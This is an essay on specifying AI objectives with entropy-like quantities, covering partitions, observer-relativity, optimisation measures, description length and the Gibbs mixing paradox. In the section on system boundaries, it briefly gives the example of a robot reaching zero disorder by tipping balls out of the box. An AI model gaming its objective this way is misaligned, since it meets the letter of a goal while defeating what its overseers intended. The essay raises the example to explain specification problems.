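# Specifying AI objectives in terms of disorder and other coarse-grained quantities

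## Disorder, descriptions and objectives

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the function of states or outcomes that designers build or train a system to increase or decrease. Most objectives that people would state in words leave out nearly all of the world's detail. For example, "keep the average waiting time low" does not specify which patients wait, and "protect the diversity of this meadow" does not specify where each plant stands. "Reduce disorder" is the same kind of objective, and it seems easy to make precise because physics and information theory both define entropy, which textbooks often describe as disorder.

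Suppose an engineer tells a household robot to reduce the disorder in a bedroom. If disorder means thermodynamic entropy, the robot should cool the room and has no reason to touch the clothes on the floor. If it means uncertainty about where things are, the robot can record their positions with a camera and leave them there. If it means untidiness, the robot needs somebody's view of what a tidy bedroom looks like. Whichever meaning is chosen, the robot can't compute disorder until somebody settles further questions, such as which arrangements of the room count as equally tidy and whether clothes pushed into the corridor still count toward the disorder.

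A *microstate* is a complete description of every part of a system. A *partition* divides the possible microstates into groups whose members are treated as alike. Choosing a partition is *coarse-graining*, and each group in it is a *macrostate*. The value of a *coarse-grained quantity* depends only on the macrostate, and therefore on the choice of partition. The *observer* is whatever supplies the partition or the probabilities, whether a person, an instrument, a model or the AI system itself.

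### A box with sixteen states

Four balls, two red and two blue, lie in a box with a left half and a right half. Only the half each ball is in can vary, so a microstate assigns "left" or "right" to each ball. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates.

An observer who cannot see colour counts the balls in the left side of the box. Her partition has five macrostates of unequal size.

| Balls on the left | Microstates (W) | log₂ W, in bits |
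|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.585 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the *Boltzmann entropy* of each macrostate, S = log W, the logarithm of the number of microstates in it. Physicists usually take the natural logarithm and multiply by Boltzmann's constant, as Styer (2000) does in *Insight into entropy*, but that changes only the units. The entropy measures how much the box can vary in detail while the observer's count stays the same. For her, moving one ball so that two-and-two becomes three-and-one lowers the entropy from 2.585 bits to 2, and gathering all four balls in either half lowers it to zero. The box also illustrates why entropy tends to rise. If someone shakes it so that each ball is equally likely to land in either half, two-and-two has a 6 in 16 chance of turning up, and "all on the left" has only a 1 in 16 chance.

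Entropy in this sense is a property of a group of arrangements, though people easily ascribe it to a single arrangement. Styer (2019), in *Entropy as Disorder*, points out that a fully specified configuration has W = 1 and so has zero entropy, whatever it looks like, and he calls the question of its entropy uninteresting. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, assign a single microstate an entropy determined by the macrostate that contains it. The two conventions differ only in how they partition the microstates, since putting each microstate in its own group gives Styer's value of zero.

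Boltzmann's formula presupposes that the observer knows which macrostate the system is in. For cases where she does not, information theory supplies a second quantity. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The *Shannon entropy* of a probability distribution is

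$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

the average uncertainty, in bits, about which possibility is the actual one. A fair coin has 1 bit, a coin with two heads has none, and n equally likely possibilities have log n, the maximum for n. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, list five conditions that single out this formula and no other. One of them, *branching*, requires the total to stay the same however one splits the inquiry into stages: the uncertainty about which group the answer lies in, plus the average uncertainty left inside the group, must equal the uncertainty about the answer.

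Branching is also what lets the two entropies fit together. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the system is in macrostate i, and $V_i$ the number of microstates in that macrostate (the W of the table). An observer who cannot tell the members of a group apart spreads $p_i$ evenly over them, so each microstate gets $p_i/V_i$. The Shannon entropy of that spread-out distribution is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{V_i} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \sum_i p_i \log V_i .$$

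Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues call this quantity *observational entropy* in *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (2020). The first term on the right is the observer's uncertainty about the macrostate. The second is the average Boltzmann entropy, the uncertainty that would remain after she observed the macrostate.

An observer who has just counted two balls on the left side of the box has no uncertainty about the macrostate, so the formula gives Boltzmann's 2.585 bits. An observer who has not looked, and who thinks all 16 microstates are equally likely, has 2.03 bits of uncertainty about the count and expects 1.97 bits to remain after counting, for a total of 4 bits, or log 16. If she learns that a coin toss decided between "all on the left" and "two on each side", she has 1 bit of uncertainty about the count and expects 1.29 bits to remain after counting.

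Neither term measures the system alone. Suppose the observer lumps all 16 microstates into one macrostate. The first term is then always zero and the total is 4 bits wherever the balls lie, so a machine with the objective of lowering the total cannot do so. Suppose instead that she gives every microstate its own group. The second term is then always zero, and any arrangement she knows exactly scores zero. Moving the balls from one known arrangement to another therefore doesn't change the total, and the only way to lower it is to find out where the balls are. Such an objective responds to the position of the balls only for partitions between these two extremes.

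*Basics of observational entropy* (2020) states that splitting macrostates into smaller ones never raises the entropy. An observer who knows the full arrangement and switches from counting balls to listing them sees the entropy of a two-and-two box fall from 2.585 bits to 0, even though no ball has moved. If the specifier does not fix the partition, that switch counts as success.

### Three things that people call disorder

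Thermodynamic entropy came first and concerns heat. To find how much it changes between two equilibrium states, one takes a reversible path between them and adds up the heat supplied, dividing each portion by the temperature at which it enters. Frigg and Werndl remark that this definition does not mention disorder or randomness, and that such ideas have no place in thermodynamics proper. Thermodynamic entropy can also be measured in bits. The mathematical physicist John Baez built *What Is Entropy?* around the puzzle of why hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 23 unknown bits per molecule. One gram of the gas therefore holds about 7 × 10²⁴ bits, compared with 4 bits for the positions of the balls. This disparity underlies the chemist Frank Lambert's 1999 claim, summarised in *Entropy Sites*, that shuffling cards or messing up a desk does not change their entropy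 at all. Lambert was speaking of thermodynamic entropy, and for a robot in a bedroom he is right for all practical purposes.

The second sense is uncertainty, which Shannon's formula measures. The formula needs probabilities but does not determine whose to use. On Frigg and Werndl's account, that depends on the source of the message. If the source works by chance, the probabilities should match those chances, and the entropy then measures an objective property of the source. If it does not, the probabilities express the beliefs of whoever receives the message, and on a subjective view of probability, two receivers with the same evidence may assign different ones.

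In the everyday sense, disorder is untidiness, which often doesn't match the other two senses. Styer's example is a bowl of ice shards left on a kitchen counter. The shards are jumbled and the meltwater is smooth, yet the water has the higher entropy. He has also shown hundreds of people two pictures, each with 169 squares scattered over 1,225 sites. A computer placed the squares at random in the first picture, and in the second it followed the extra rule that no two squares may touch. Most people, including physicists, pick the second picture as typical of the higher entropy because it looks even and featureless. The correct choice is the first, because the extra rule reduces the number of possible patterns, and a random scatter has clumps and holes. People also disagree about what counts as disorder. Styer quotes two critics, writing within six years of each other, who found "a deliberate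 disorder" and "a strong basic structure" in the same Jackson Pollock painting.

People confuse the three partly for a mathematical reason. Šafránek and colleagues note that for systems in equilibrium the main definitions of entropy converge on one value, the logarithm of the number of states that the fixed constraints allow, so nobody working on such systems has to distinguish them. Away from equilibrium, or with only a few particles, the values differ. The other reason is historical. Rudolf Clausius coined "entropy" in 1865 without mentioning disorder, and Hermann von Helmholtz called it a measure of disorder in 1882. Helmholtz was discussing the motion of heat, and Styer grants that the comparison is fair for a gas with no outside forces. Styer guesses that Henry Adams's autobiography, which came out in 1918, then spread the idea to the public, who applied it to all kinds of things.

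Entropy is linked with tidiness because people call an arrangement orderly when it belongs to a small set that they care about, and small sets have low entropy. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Twelve positions lie one move from the solved cube, so that set has an entropy of about 3.6 bits, against roughly 65 for the set of all positions. Any other set of twelve positions has the same entropy, but these twelve are special because people want to solve the cube. Anyone who specifies an objective using entropy as a proxy for tidiness has to build people's preferences into the partition, since the entropy formula does not contain them.

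### Relative to an observer, without being a matter of opinion

A quantity can depend on somebody's partition without being arbitrary, as the philosopher John Searle's work on money shows. *Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) separates features of the world that exist independently of observers, such as mass and tectonic plates, from those that exist only relative to observers. Searle's rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Money fails this test because the physics and chemistry of a twenty-dollar bill do not make it money; people have to treat it as money.

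Searle separates that distinction from the one between claims that anyone can check and claims that are matters of opinion. Anyone can check that Rembrandt was born in 1606, but whether he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion. The two distinctions are independent. The paper in Searle's hand is a twenty-dollar bill only relative to observers, yet somebody who denies that it is one is mistaken.

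Similarly, an *observer-relative* quantity has a value only once someone specifies an observer. "The two-and-two box has 2.585 bits for an observer who counts balls on the left" is observer-relative, and anyone can verify it by listing the six arrangements. "The two-and-two box is a mess" is closer to the remark about Rubens. The comparison with money ends there, because money needs the acceptance of a whole community, while a single person can fix a partition, and so can a sensor with limited resolution and no attitudes. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether thermodynamic entropy is observer-relative. Still, anyone who writes an objective in terms of an observer-relative quantity can make it exact by naming the observer.

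### What the specifier has to settle

Other summaries raise the same difficulties. An average waiting time depends on whether the average is taken over patients or clinics, and on whether patients who give up and go home still count. For diversity, even the choice of formula is open. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi doubted that a measure of information must satisfy branching. Without that condition, as Frigg and Werndl explain, there is a family of entropies with a free parameter q, and Shannon's entropy is the case q = 1. Suppose one meadow has two plant species in equal shares, and another has one species that makes up 80 per cent and twenty rare ones that make up 1 per cent each. At q = 1 the second meadow is more diverse, with 1.59 bits to the first one's 1. At q = 2, which gives rare species less influence, the second meadow drops to 0.64 bits while the first stays at 1, so the first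 is more diverse. A machine told to increase diversity would therefore favour different meadows under the two settings.

For "reduce disorder", once the specifier has chosen among the three senses and has a formula, these choices remain:

1. The partition: which microstates count as alike. Counting balls on the left makes it progress to gather them in one half. An observer who also saw colour would draw other groups and get other numbers.

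2. The weights on the microstates. The usual formula treats all of them as equally likely before anyone measures. Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, turn that assumption into a separate input, a prior distribution that encodes what one already knows about the system. Suppose a rod joins the two red balls so that they always share a half. Eight of the 16 microstates drop out, and the five macrostates now hold 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The partition is the same as before, but going from two-and-two to three-and-one no longer lowers the entropy, which is 1 bit in both cases.

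3. The boundary of the system. If only the contents of the box count, a robot can reach zero by tipping the balls onto the floor, since an empty box has one arrangement. Treating the parts of a system separately is no way round this. The count on the left fixes the count on the right, so adding up the uncertainty about each half counts the same ignorance twice. Šafránek and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a term for the correlation between the parts.

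4. The observer whose probabilities go into the formula. For the person who has counted two balls on the left the box holds 2.585 bits, and for the person beside her who has not looked it holds 4. An AI system may know more than either of them, or less.

5. The means of measurement. *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) takes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes the rule that one must decide at the outset "which macroscopic variables or degrees of freedom we shall measure and/or control". A partition on paper is of little use if the sensors cannot deliver it. Give the robot a detector that reports only whether the left half is empty, and the macrostates hold 1 and 15 microstates. Gathering all four balls on the left then achieves nothing (3.91 bits before and after), while gathering them on the right brings the entropy to zero.

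6. What happens when any of these changes. A better camera refines the partition, new evidence shifts the probabilities, and somebody may carry a fifth ball into the room. Each of these can move the number without the robot having tidied or untidied anything, so the specifier has to say in advance whether the robot keeps the old description, translates it into the new one, or stops and asks.

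## Choosing which states count as alike

The observer who counted balls in the four-ball box could not see colour. Suppose a second observer can, and records how many reds and how many blues are on the left. This partition has nine macrostates instead of five. Both observers look at a box with the two reds on the left and the two blues on the right. Someone then moves the blues to the left one at a time.

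| Balls on the left | Colour-blind observer | Colour-seeing observer |
|---|---|---|
| Both reds | 6 arrangements, 2.585 bits | 1 arrangement, 0 bits |
| Both reds, one blue | 4 arrangements, 2 bits | 2 arrangements, 1 bit |
| All four | 1 arrangement, 0 bits | 1 arrangement, 0 bits |

The first move lowers the entropy for the colour-blind observer and raises it for the colour-seeing one. A robot that judges one move at a time would make that move under the colour-blind partition and refuse it under the colour-seeing one. A robot that plans two moves ahead would empty the right half under the colour-blind partition, but it would have no reason to touch the box under the colour-seeing one, because the entropy there starts at zero.

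The colour-seeing partition only splits the groups of the colour-blind one, so the right-hand figure is never higher than the left-hand one. This comparison is of a single state under two partitions, and it does not determine whether the entropy rises or falls when the state changes.

If neither partition is a refinement of the other, the same change can increase disorder for one observer and reduce it for another. Suppose one red and one blue ball are heavy, the other two are light, and a third observer can feel weight but not see colour. Starting again with both reds on the left, someone exchanges the light red for the heavy blue. For the colour-seeing observer, the box goes from sorted (0 bits) to fully mixed (2 bits). For the weigher, it goes from 2 bits to 0, because both heavy balls are now on the left. For the colour-blind observer, it stays at 2.585 bits. All three can agree on every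 figure and still want different things done to the box.

### Partitions drawn after the fact

Every microstate is perfectly ordered under some partition, because a specifier can put that microstate in a group by itself and the remaining fifteen in a second group. The detector that reports only whether the left half is empty groups the states this way for "all on the right."

A less contrived version uses only ordinary sorting. In *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, Rovelli (2014) imagines many balls moving about in a box. If the balls that start on the left are coloured red, the starting state has low entropy with respect to colour, and almost any motion will mix the colours and raise it. The quantities that make a state look special are, in his words, "easily determined by the state itself". In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, Rovelli (2015) applies this to both ends of one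 history. Entropy rises for an observer who tracks the balls that began on the right, and falls for one who tracks the balls that will end on the left. Rovelli uses this to support a speculative idea about cosmology, that the universe's low entropy in the past may reflect which variables we interact with. Even without the cosmology, the construction matters to anyone specifying an objective, because it means that almost any sequence of events counts as tidying under one partition and untidying under another.

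Some obvious restrictions on partitions do not prevent this. Limiting the number of groups fails because two groups are enough. Setting a minimum group size also fails. If every group must hold at least four of the 16 arrangements, no arrangement can score below 2 bits, but any arrangement can still be given that best score by putting it in a group of four.

Fixing the partition before anyone knows which state the system is in helps more. With M groups, at most M microstates can have zero entropy, and at most M × 2ˢ can have s bits or less. A hundred balls have about 10³⁰ arrangements, and if these are partitioned into a million groups, at most a million arrangements can count as perfectly ordered. But a specifier who has a particular arrangement in mind can still choose in advance a partition that gives it low entropy.

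A symmetry requirement closes that gap. The specifier states which parts can be exchanged without making a difference, and arrangements that differ only by such exchanges must be in the same group. If all four balls are interchangeable, only "all left" and "all right" can score zero. If only balls of the same colour are interchangeable, the four arrangements that keep each colour together on one side can score zero. The other twelve cannot score zero under any partition that meets the requirement. The specifier still has to decide which parts are interchangeable, but people can usually do that for cutlery or warehouse stock, and someone else can check the decision.

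Rovelli argues that physics restricts the choice of macroscopic variables, because they are the ones through which a system acts on something outside it. Air that pushes on a single piston has an entropy function that depends on its volume. The same air has a different entropy function if it pushes on two pistons, one with a filter that passes oxygen and one with a filter that passes nitrogen. This restriction rules out partitions that no instrument could implement, but it leaves a great many. Rovelli's own model has a set of large balls and, for every possible subset of them, a small ball attracted only to the members of that subset. For almost any history, at least one small ball is coupled to a variable whose entropy rises and another to a variable whose entropy falls. The philosopher David Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental interactions. Rovelli replied that these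 few interactions create innumerable channels, and that human eyes, for example, pick out three colour variables from an enormous range of possible light signals. So physical coupling constrains an objective only after the person specifying it has named the instrument.

Barkan (2024), in *On the convergence of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium*, objects that physicists choose the cells of the standard partition arbitrarily, and replaces them with a list of observables. The method takes the most spread-out probability distribution that has the same average value as the original distribution for every observable on the list. Ordinary coarse-graining is the special case in which each observable indicates only whether the system is in a given cell. For a machine with known sensors, such a list may be easier to write than a partition, but someone still has to choose the observables.

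A specifier also cannot use the entropy of the full, fine-grained distribution to avoid choosing which states count as alike. Barkan explains that this entropy stays constant in an isolated system that obeys classical mechanics. If the system includes the robot and everything it touches, an objective based on this entropy gives every plan the same score.

### Weights and coordinates

Counting arrangements gives each of them equal weight. A continuous quantity such as a length has infinitely many values, so the sum in Shannon's formula becomes an integral over a probability density p(x):

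$$h = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx .$$

If x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 and its differential entropy h is 0 bits. If the scale is relabelled so that every reading doubles, the density becomes ½ between 0 and 2 and h becomes 1 bit, although nothing in the world has changed. h is negative when a quantity is spread evenly over less than one unit.

Doubling the scale adds one bit to the entropy of every distribution, so it does not affect the difference in entropy before and after a change. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can alter that difference. Suppose a machine cuts cubes, and the specifier puts cubes with sides of 0 to 1 cm in one group and cubes with sides of 2 to 2.5 cm in another. By side length, the groups have sizes 1 and 0.5, so their Boltzmann entropies are 0 and −1 bits, and going from small cubes to large ones lowers the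 entropy by 1 bit. By volume, the groups run from 0 to 1 cm³ and from 8 to about 15.6 cm³, so their entropies are 0 and 2.93 bits, and the same change raises the entropy. The groups contain the same cubes in both cases, but the weighting inside them differs because equal steps in length are not equal steps in volume.

The standard fix is to choose a reference weighting m(x) and replace p(x) inside the logarithm with p(x)/m(x). The result no longer depends on the coordinates, as long as m is converted along with p. But m is then an explicit part of the objective, and whoever specifies the objective has to justify it.

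### Measuring how far a result was optimised

Similar choices arise in measuring how strongly a process steers the world towards preferred outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the outcome space that is at least as good as the outcome reached. Reaching the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes gives −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

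Yudkowsky notes that this is an entropy calculation. With N equally weighted outcomes, the measure is log N minus the logarithm of the number of outcomes that are at least as good. The set of outcomes at least as good serves as the macrostate, so a different preference ordering produces different sets. If lower entropy counts as better in the four-ball box, all 16 arrangements are at least as good as the starting one for the colour-blind observer, so it scores 0 bits. After the first blue ball moves, ten arrangements are at least as good, and the score rises to 0.68 bits. For the colour-seeing observer, the same move raises the number of arrangements at least as good from four to twelve, so the score falls from 2 bits to 0.42.

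Yudkowsky's account also explains how anything can improve even though, by the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its setting. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and at least one bit must move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total entropy has not fallen, but people care about the switch and not about the photon. He adds that the second law would make optimisation impossible if preferences did not distinguish variables that matter from those that don't.

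A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of ways to measure optimisation, pointed out a problem with counting outcomes. If the list of outcomes is extended with a vast number in which the laws of physics break down, all ranked at the bottom, then any process that leaves physics intact looks like an extraordinarily powerful optimiser. The review therefore weights outcomes by a default distribution, the probabilities one would assign if the process did not act. In the discussion of the review, someone imagines assigning a probability of 1/2048 to a room being tidy without a robot's help. If the robot tidies the room, it has exerted 11 bits of optimisation. If a flatmate would have tidied it half the time, the same work would count as 1 bit.

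Participants disagreed about where the default comes from. One held that finding it is the entire problem, since the probability of a tidy room without the robot seems to describe someone's beliefs rather than the room. Another replied that one could run a controlled experiment by setting up the same mess twice, once with the robot and once without. This works for bedrooms, where one can repeat the conditions, but not for events that happen only once.

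When outcomes are continuous, the score again depends on the choice of coordinates. A commenter on the *draft introduction to optimization* applies Yudkowsky's measure to the numbers between 0 and 1, weighted evenly. If lower numbers are better, reaching 0.25 scores 2 bits. The same result scores 4 bits if the squares of the numbers are weighted evenly instead, because the square of 0.25 is 0.0625.

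Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores whether second place was nearly as good as first. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by using utilities, which represent how much better one outcome is than another. The version it examines measures each utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Adding an imaginary outcome with a hugely negative utility changes this score, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. The differences among the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from the imaginary one, so the score approaches Yudkowsky's. The paper does not find a satisfactory replacement.

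### Any goal can be a description length

Someone specifying an objective might try to avoid these difficulties by asking for a world that is simple to describe. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a state in a given code. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, showed that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length in a suitable code. Ortega and Braun had proved a closely related result in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009).

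The derivation is short. An efficient code gives short strings to the states that some model m considers probable, and the best code for m spends −log₂ m(x) bits on state x. (The lengths need not be whole numbers, because coding many states together brings the average as close to this value as one likes.) Take any utility function u over finitely many states and build a model from it:

$$m(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} 2^{u(x')} .$$

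Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the code for x is then

$$L(x) = -\log_2 m(x) = \log_2 Z - u(x) .$$

Suppose an action leads to various states with various probabilities. Averaging over them gives

$$\text{expected length} = \log_2 Z - \text{expected utility} .$$

Z is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description. The conversion also works in reverse, since any code defines a utility function equal to the negative of the description length.

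With three states worth 0, 1 and 2, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

| Utility | Probability in the model | Code length, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

The equivalence also holds for gambles. A fair coin toss between the worst and best states has an expected utility of 1 and an expected length of 1.81 bits, the same as getting the middle state for certain. If the chance of the best state rises to three quarters, the expected utility rises to 1.5 and the expected length falls to 1.31 bits.

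Suppose the three states are a wrecked bedroom, a half-tidied one and a tidy one. If the tidy room has utility 2 and the wrecked room 0, minimising description length means tidying. If the two utilities are swapped, the wrecked room gets the 0.81-bit description, so minimising description length means wrecking it. An instruction to reduce description length therefore excludes no goals until the specifier names a code, such as a particular image compressor applied to the picture from a ceiling camera. People can then test whether that code gives a shorter description to a made bed or to a room with the lights off.

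Splitting the expected length into two parts shows where the goal enters. Let q be the distribution of states that an action produces. Then

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log_2 m(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)} .$$

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the outcome. The second, called the *relative entropy*, measures how far q is from the model. An action that is certain to wreck the room and one that is certain to tidy it both have zero Shannon entropy. With the tidy room worth 2, the relative entropy is 2.81 bits for wrecking and 0.81 bits for tidying, so the difference between the two actions comes entirely from the specifier's model.

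Such an agent makes the world resemble its model only when it cannot change the entropy. If it reproduced the model's probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 exactly, the relative entropy would be zero and the Shannon entropy 1.38 bits, for a total of 1.38 bits. Producing the tidy room every time would lower the total to 0.81 bits.

The number of bits saved also doesn't measure how much an agent has achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this objection because the units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 changes the code lengths to 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits. Every choice between actions stays the same, but each step up now saves 2 bits instead of 1. Ortega and Braun's theorem allows the same rescaling through an adjustable factor that multiplies the utilities. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes this factor as a conversion factor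 between utility and information.

### Infinite worlds and unbounded utilities

The derivation assumed finitely many states, and critics have asked what happens without that assumption. Some utility functions have no upper limit, such as one that awards a point for every paperclip. A code length cannot fall below zero, so it seems that a code must have a best state, while the paperclip utility has none. Utility functions with no lower limit don't raise this problem, because a state with a very negative utility gets a tiny probability and a very long code.

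One reply is that if the world has only finitely many possible states, the utility has a maximum. Another allows any number of paperclips, but starts by capping the count at n and then raises the cap without limit. For a given cap, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and a world with k paperclips has a description of almost exactly n + 1 − k bits. As the cap rises, all these lengths grow without limit, but one more paperclip always shortens the description by one bit. An agent that compares two definite outcomes needs only the difference between their description lengths.

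The reply preserves comparisons between states but no longer provides a code. In the limit, the probabilities don't add up to 1 and no state has a finite description, so only differences in description length are meaningful, such as one state's description being three bits shorter than another's. Comparisons between gambles can also fail, because a gamble over unboundedly many paperclips may have infinite expected utility, and the difference between two infinities is undefined.

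Ortega and Braun state their theorem for any countable set of outcomes whose values have an upper bound. When there are infinitely many outcomes, however, that bound does not guarantee that the sum Z is finite. If infinitely many outcomes have the value 0, for example, each adds 1 to Z, so Z is infinite. The values also have to fall fast enough for the sum to converge. This problem does not arise for a robot whose sensors and memory distinguish only finitely many states.

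### Checking actions against several partitions

A specifier who can't settle on one partition can still find out which actions depend on the choice:

1. List the partitions that a reasonable person might have meant, together with the plausible weightings for each.
2. For each available action, compute the change in entropy under every entry on the list. If the result of the action is uncertain, use the average change.
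3. Keep only the sign of each change, and separate the actions on which all the signs agree from the rest.

The box can serve as a test case, with both red balls and the heavy blue ball on the left and the light blue ball on the right. There are four ways to move a single ball.

| Move | Colour-blind | Colour-seeing | Weigher | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blue to the left | −2 | −1 | −1 | All fall |
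| Heavy red to the right | +0.585 | +1 | +1 | All rise |
| Heavy blue to the right | +0.585 | −1 | +1 | Disputed |
| Light red to the right | +0.585 | +1 | −1 | Disputed |

A robot can make the first move and rule out the second without knowing whose partition its owner had in mind. For the other two, it has to ask its owner or leave the balls alone. The signs of the entropy changes are useful here because they do not depend on the base of the logarithm or on how one observer's gain in bits is weighed against another's. A zero means only that the entropy is the same before and after. This can happen even when the observer sees the box change, so the specifier should record zeros separately and not count them as approval.

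The result also depends on whether the robot checks single steps or whole plans. With only the two reds on the left, carrying both blues over lowers the entropy for the colour-blind observer and the weigher. For the colour-seeing observer, the first step raises the entropy, but the whole plan leaves it unchanged. A robot that checks every step by that observer's entropy would not start, and one that checks only the end could leave a mess if interrupted halfway.

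Adding a partition to the list can remove actions from the agreed set but never add any, so a longer list makes the robot more cautious. A list of every partition would make it useless, because every action that changes one microstate into another would be disputed. Such an action raises the entropy under the partition that isolates the old microstate and lowers it under the partition that isolates the new one. The check therefore needs a rule for which partitions to admit, such as requiring that a partition respect the exchanges the specifier has declared irrelevant.

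## Whether disorder depends on the observer

Someone choosing among several admissible partitions might hope that physics determines which one to use. Engineers can look up the entropy of steam in a table without choosing a partition themselves, but physicists and philosophers disagree about whether these values describe the steam alone. A common example in this debate is the mixing of two gases, which Josiah Willard Gibbs, a founder of statistical mechanics, analysed in 1875.

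### Mixing two gases

A wall divides a container into equal halves, and each half holds one mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the wall, and the molecules spread through the whole container. If the two gases differ, each ends up with twice the volume it had. Doubling the volume of a mole of ideal gas at constant temperature adds R ln 2 to its entropy, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. The total increase is therefore

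$$\Delta S = 2R\ln 2 \approx 11.5\ \text{J/K}.$$

In the units of the four-ball box, the entropy increase is one bit per molecule, because a molecule's kind used to determine which half it was in and no longer does. If the gases are the same, the entropy doesn't change.

Gibbs noticed that the increase does not depend on how different the gases are, as long as they differ. Two almost indistinguishable gases gain the full 11.5 J/K, but two identical ones gain nothing. Later writers called this jump Gibbs's paradox, but Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had already explained it. When the entropy of the gases rises, returning them to their original state leaves a change somewhere else, such as a lowered weight. Returning them to that state means restoring only a few quantities, such as volume, energy and composition. For two different gases, this requires sending every molecule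 back to the half it came from, while for a single gas, putting the wall back is enough.

In *The Science of $\Theta \Delta^{cs}$* (the symbols abbreviate "thermo-dynamics"), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2020) illustrates the sudden jump with immortal ants crawling towards a hill one metre high. An ant with any speed above zero eventually reaches the top, but an ant with zero speed stays at the bottom. Very similar gases likewise take longer to separate, but the delay makes no difference because thermodynamic entropy is a limit over all available processes, however slow.

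### Two kinds of argon

Chemists today assign zero entropy change to the mixing of two samples of argon, and their measurements agree. Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element. If a container happened to have pure A1 on one side and pure A2 on the other, today's chemists could not know it and would record no entropy change when the gases mixed. Chemists in the next century, who have Whifnium, would record an increase of 11.5 J/K for a process that could be identical down to the path of every atom.

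The new figure has measurable consequences. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through and blocks A1. The chemists place it beside the wall and remove the wall. A2 seeps through until its pressure is the same on both sides of the piston, while A1 pushes from one side only. If the piston moves slowly and the container draws in enough heat to stay at 300 K, the expanding A1 does about 1.7 kJ of work. A second piston, made of another new element that blocks A2 and lets A1 through, yields the same amount. The total, 3.5 kJ, equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy of mixing. Without such pistons, the gases mix just as thoroughly but do no work.

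The experiment with the pistons looks like a violation of the second law to someone who has never heard of the two kinds of argon. The argon seems to end in the state it began in, yet heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. Jaynes concludes that the law should be stated more modestly, as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating the variables chosen at the outset. Someone who knew that A2 itself comes in two kinds could in turn fool the better-informed chemists.

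Real cases come close to this story. Jaynes remarks that the discovery of isotopes very nearly matched it. Myrvold quotes the physicist Nicolaas van Kampen, who pointed out that engineers' steam tables do not account for steam being a mixture of ordinary and heavy water. He also quotes the mathematician Harold Grad on the spin-echo experiment, in which an experimenter prepares a highly ordered microscopic state and later, in effect, reverses all the velocities. Grad held that people with the equipment to do this should use a different entropy from people without it.

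### What people know and what they can do

Jaynes takes the argon story to show that entropy represents human information about microstates. Two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong, because they have different observations in mind and so place it in different macrostates. His best argument is that what people can get from a system depends on the information they have. The number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, he says, and it depends on how much that person knows about fish. Similarly, the work someone can extract from a gas depends on knowing which interactions will release energy.

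However, the story cannot show that knowledge is what matters, because the chemists learn about the two kinds of argon at the same time as they acquire the pistons. Jaynes himself attributes their greater knowledge to their greater control.

Myrvold separates the two and makes entropy depend on control. On his account, a thermodynamic theory consists of a system and a list of possible manipulations, $\mathcal M$. To compare states a and b, one considers every way of getting from a to b that the list allows. For each one, one takes the heat $Q_i$ that the system absorbs from each heat reservoir, divides it by the reservoir's temperature $T_i$, and adds up the results. The entropy difference is the least upper bound of these sums, the smallest number that none of them exceeds:

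$$S_{\mathcal M}(a \to b) = \sup_{M \in \mathcal M(a\to b)} \sum_i \frac{Q_i}{T_i}.$$

If the list includes the two pistons, the argon can absorb up to 3.5 kJ of heat at 300 K while it mixes, so the entropy difference between the mixed and unmixed containers is 11.5 J/K. If nothing on the list acts differently on A1 and A2, the two containers count as the same state and the entropy difference is zero.

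This definition disagrees with one based on observation in two kinds of case. If two gases have different colours but nothing on the list can exploit the difference, Myrvold assigns no entropy of mixing, even though anyone can watch them mix. He does assign one when two gases respond differently to a piston, even if no measuring instrument can tell them apart.

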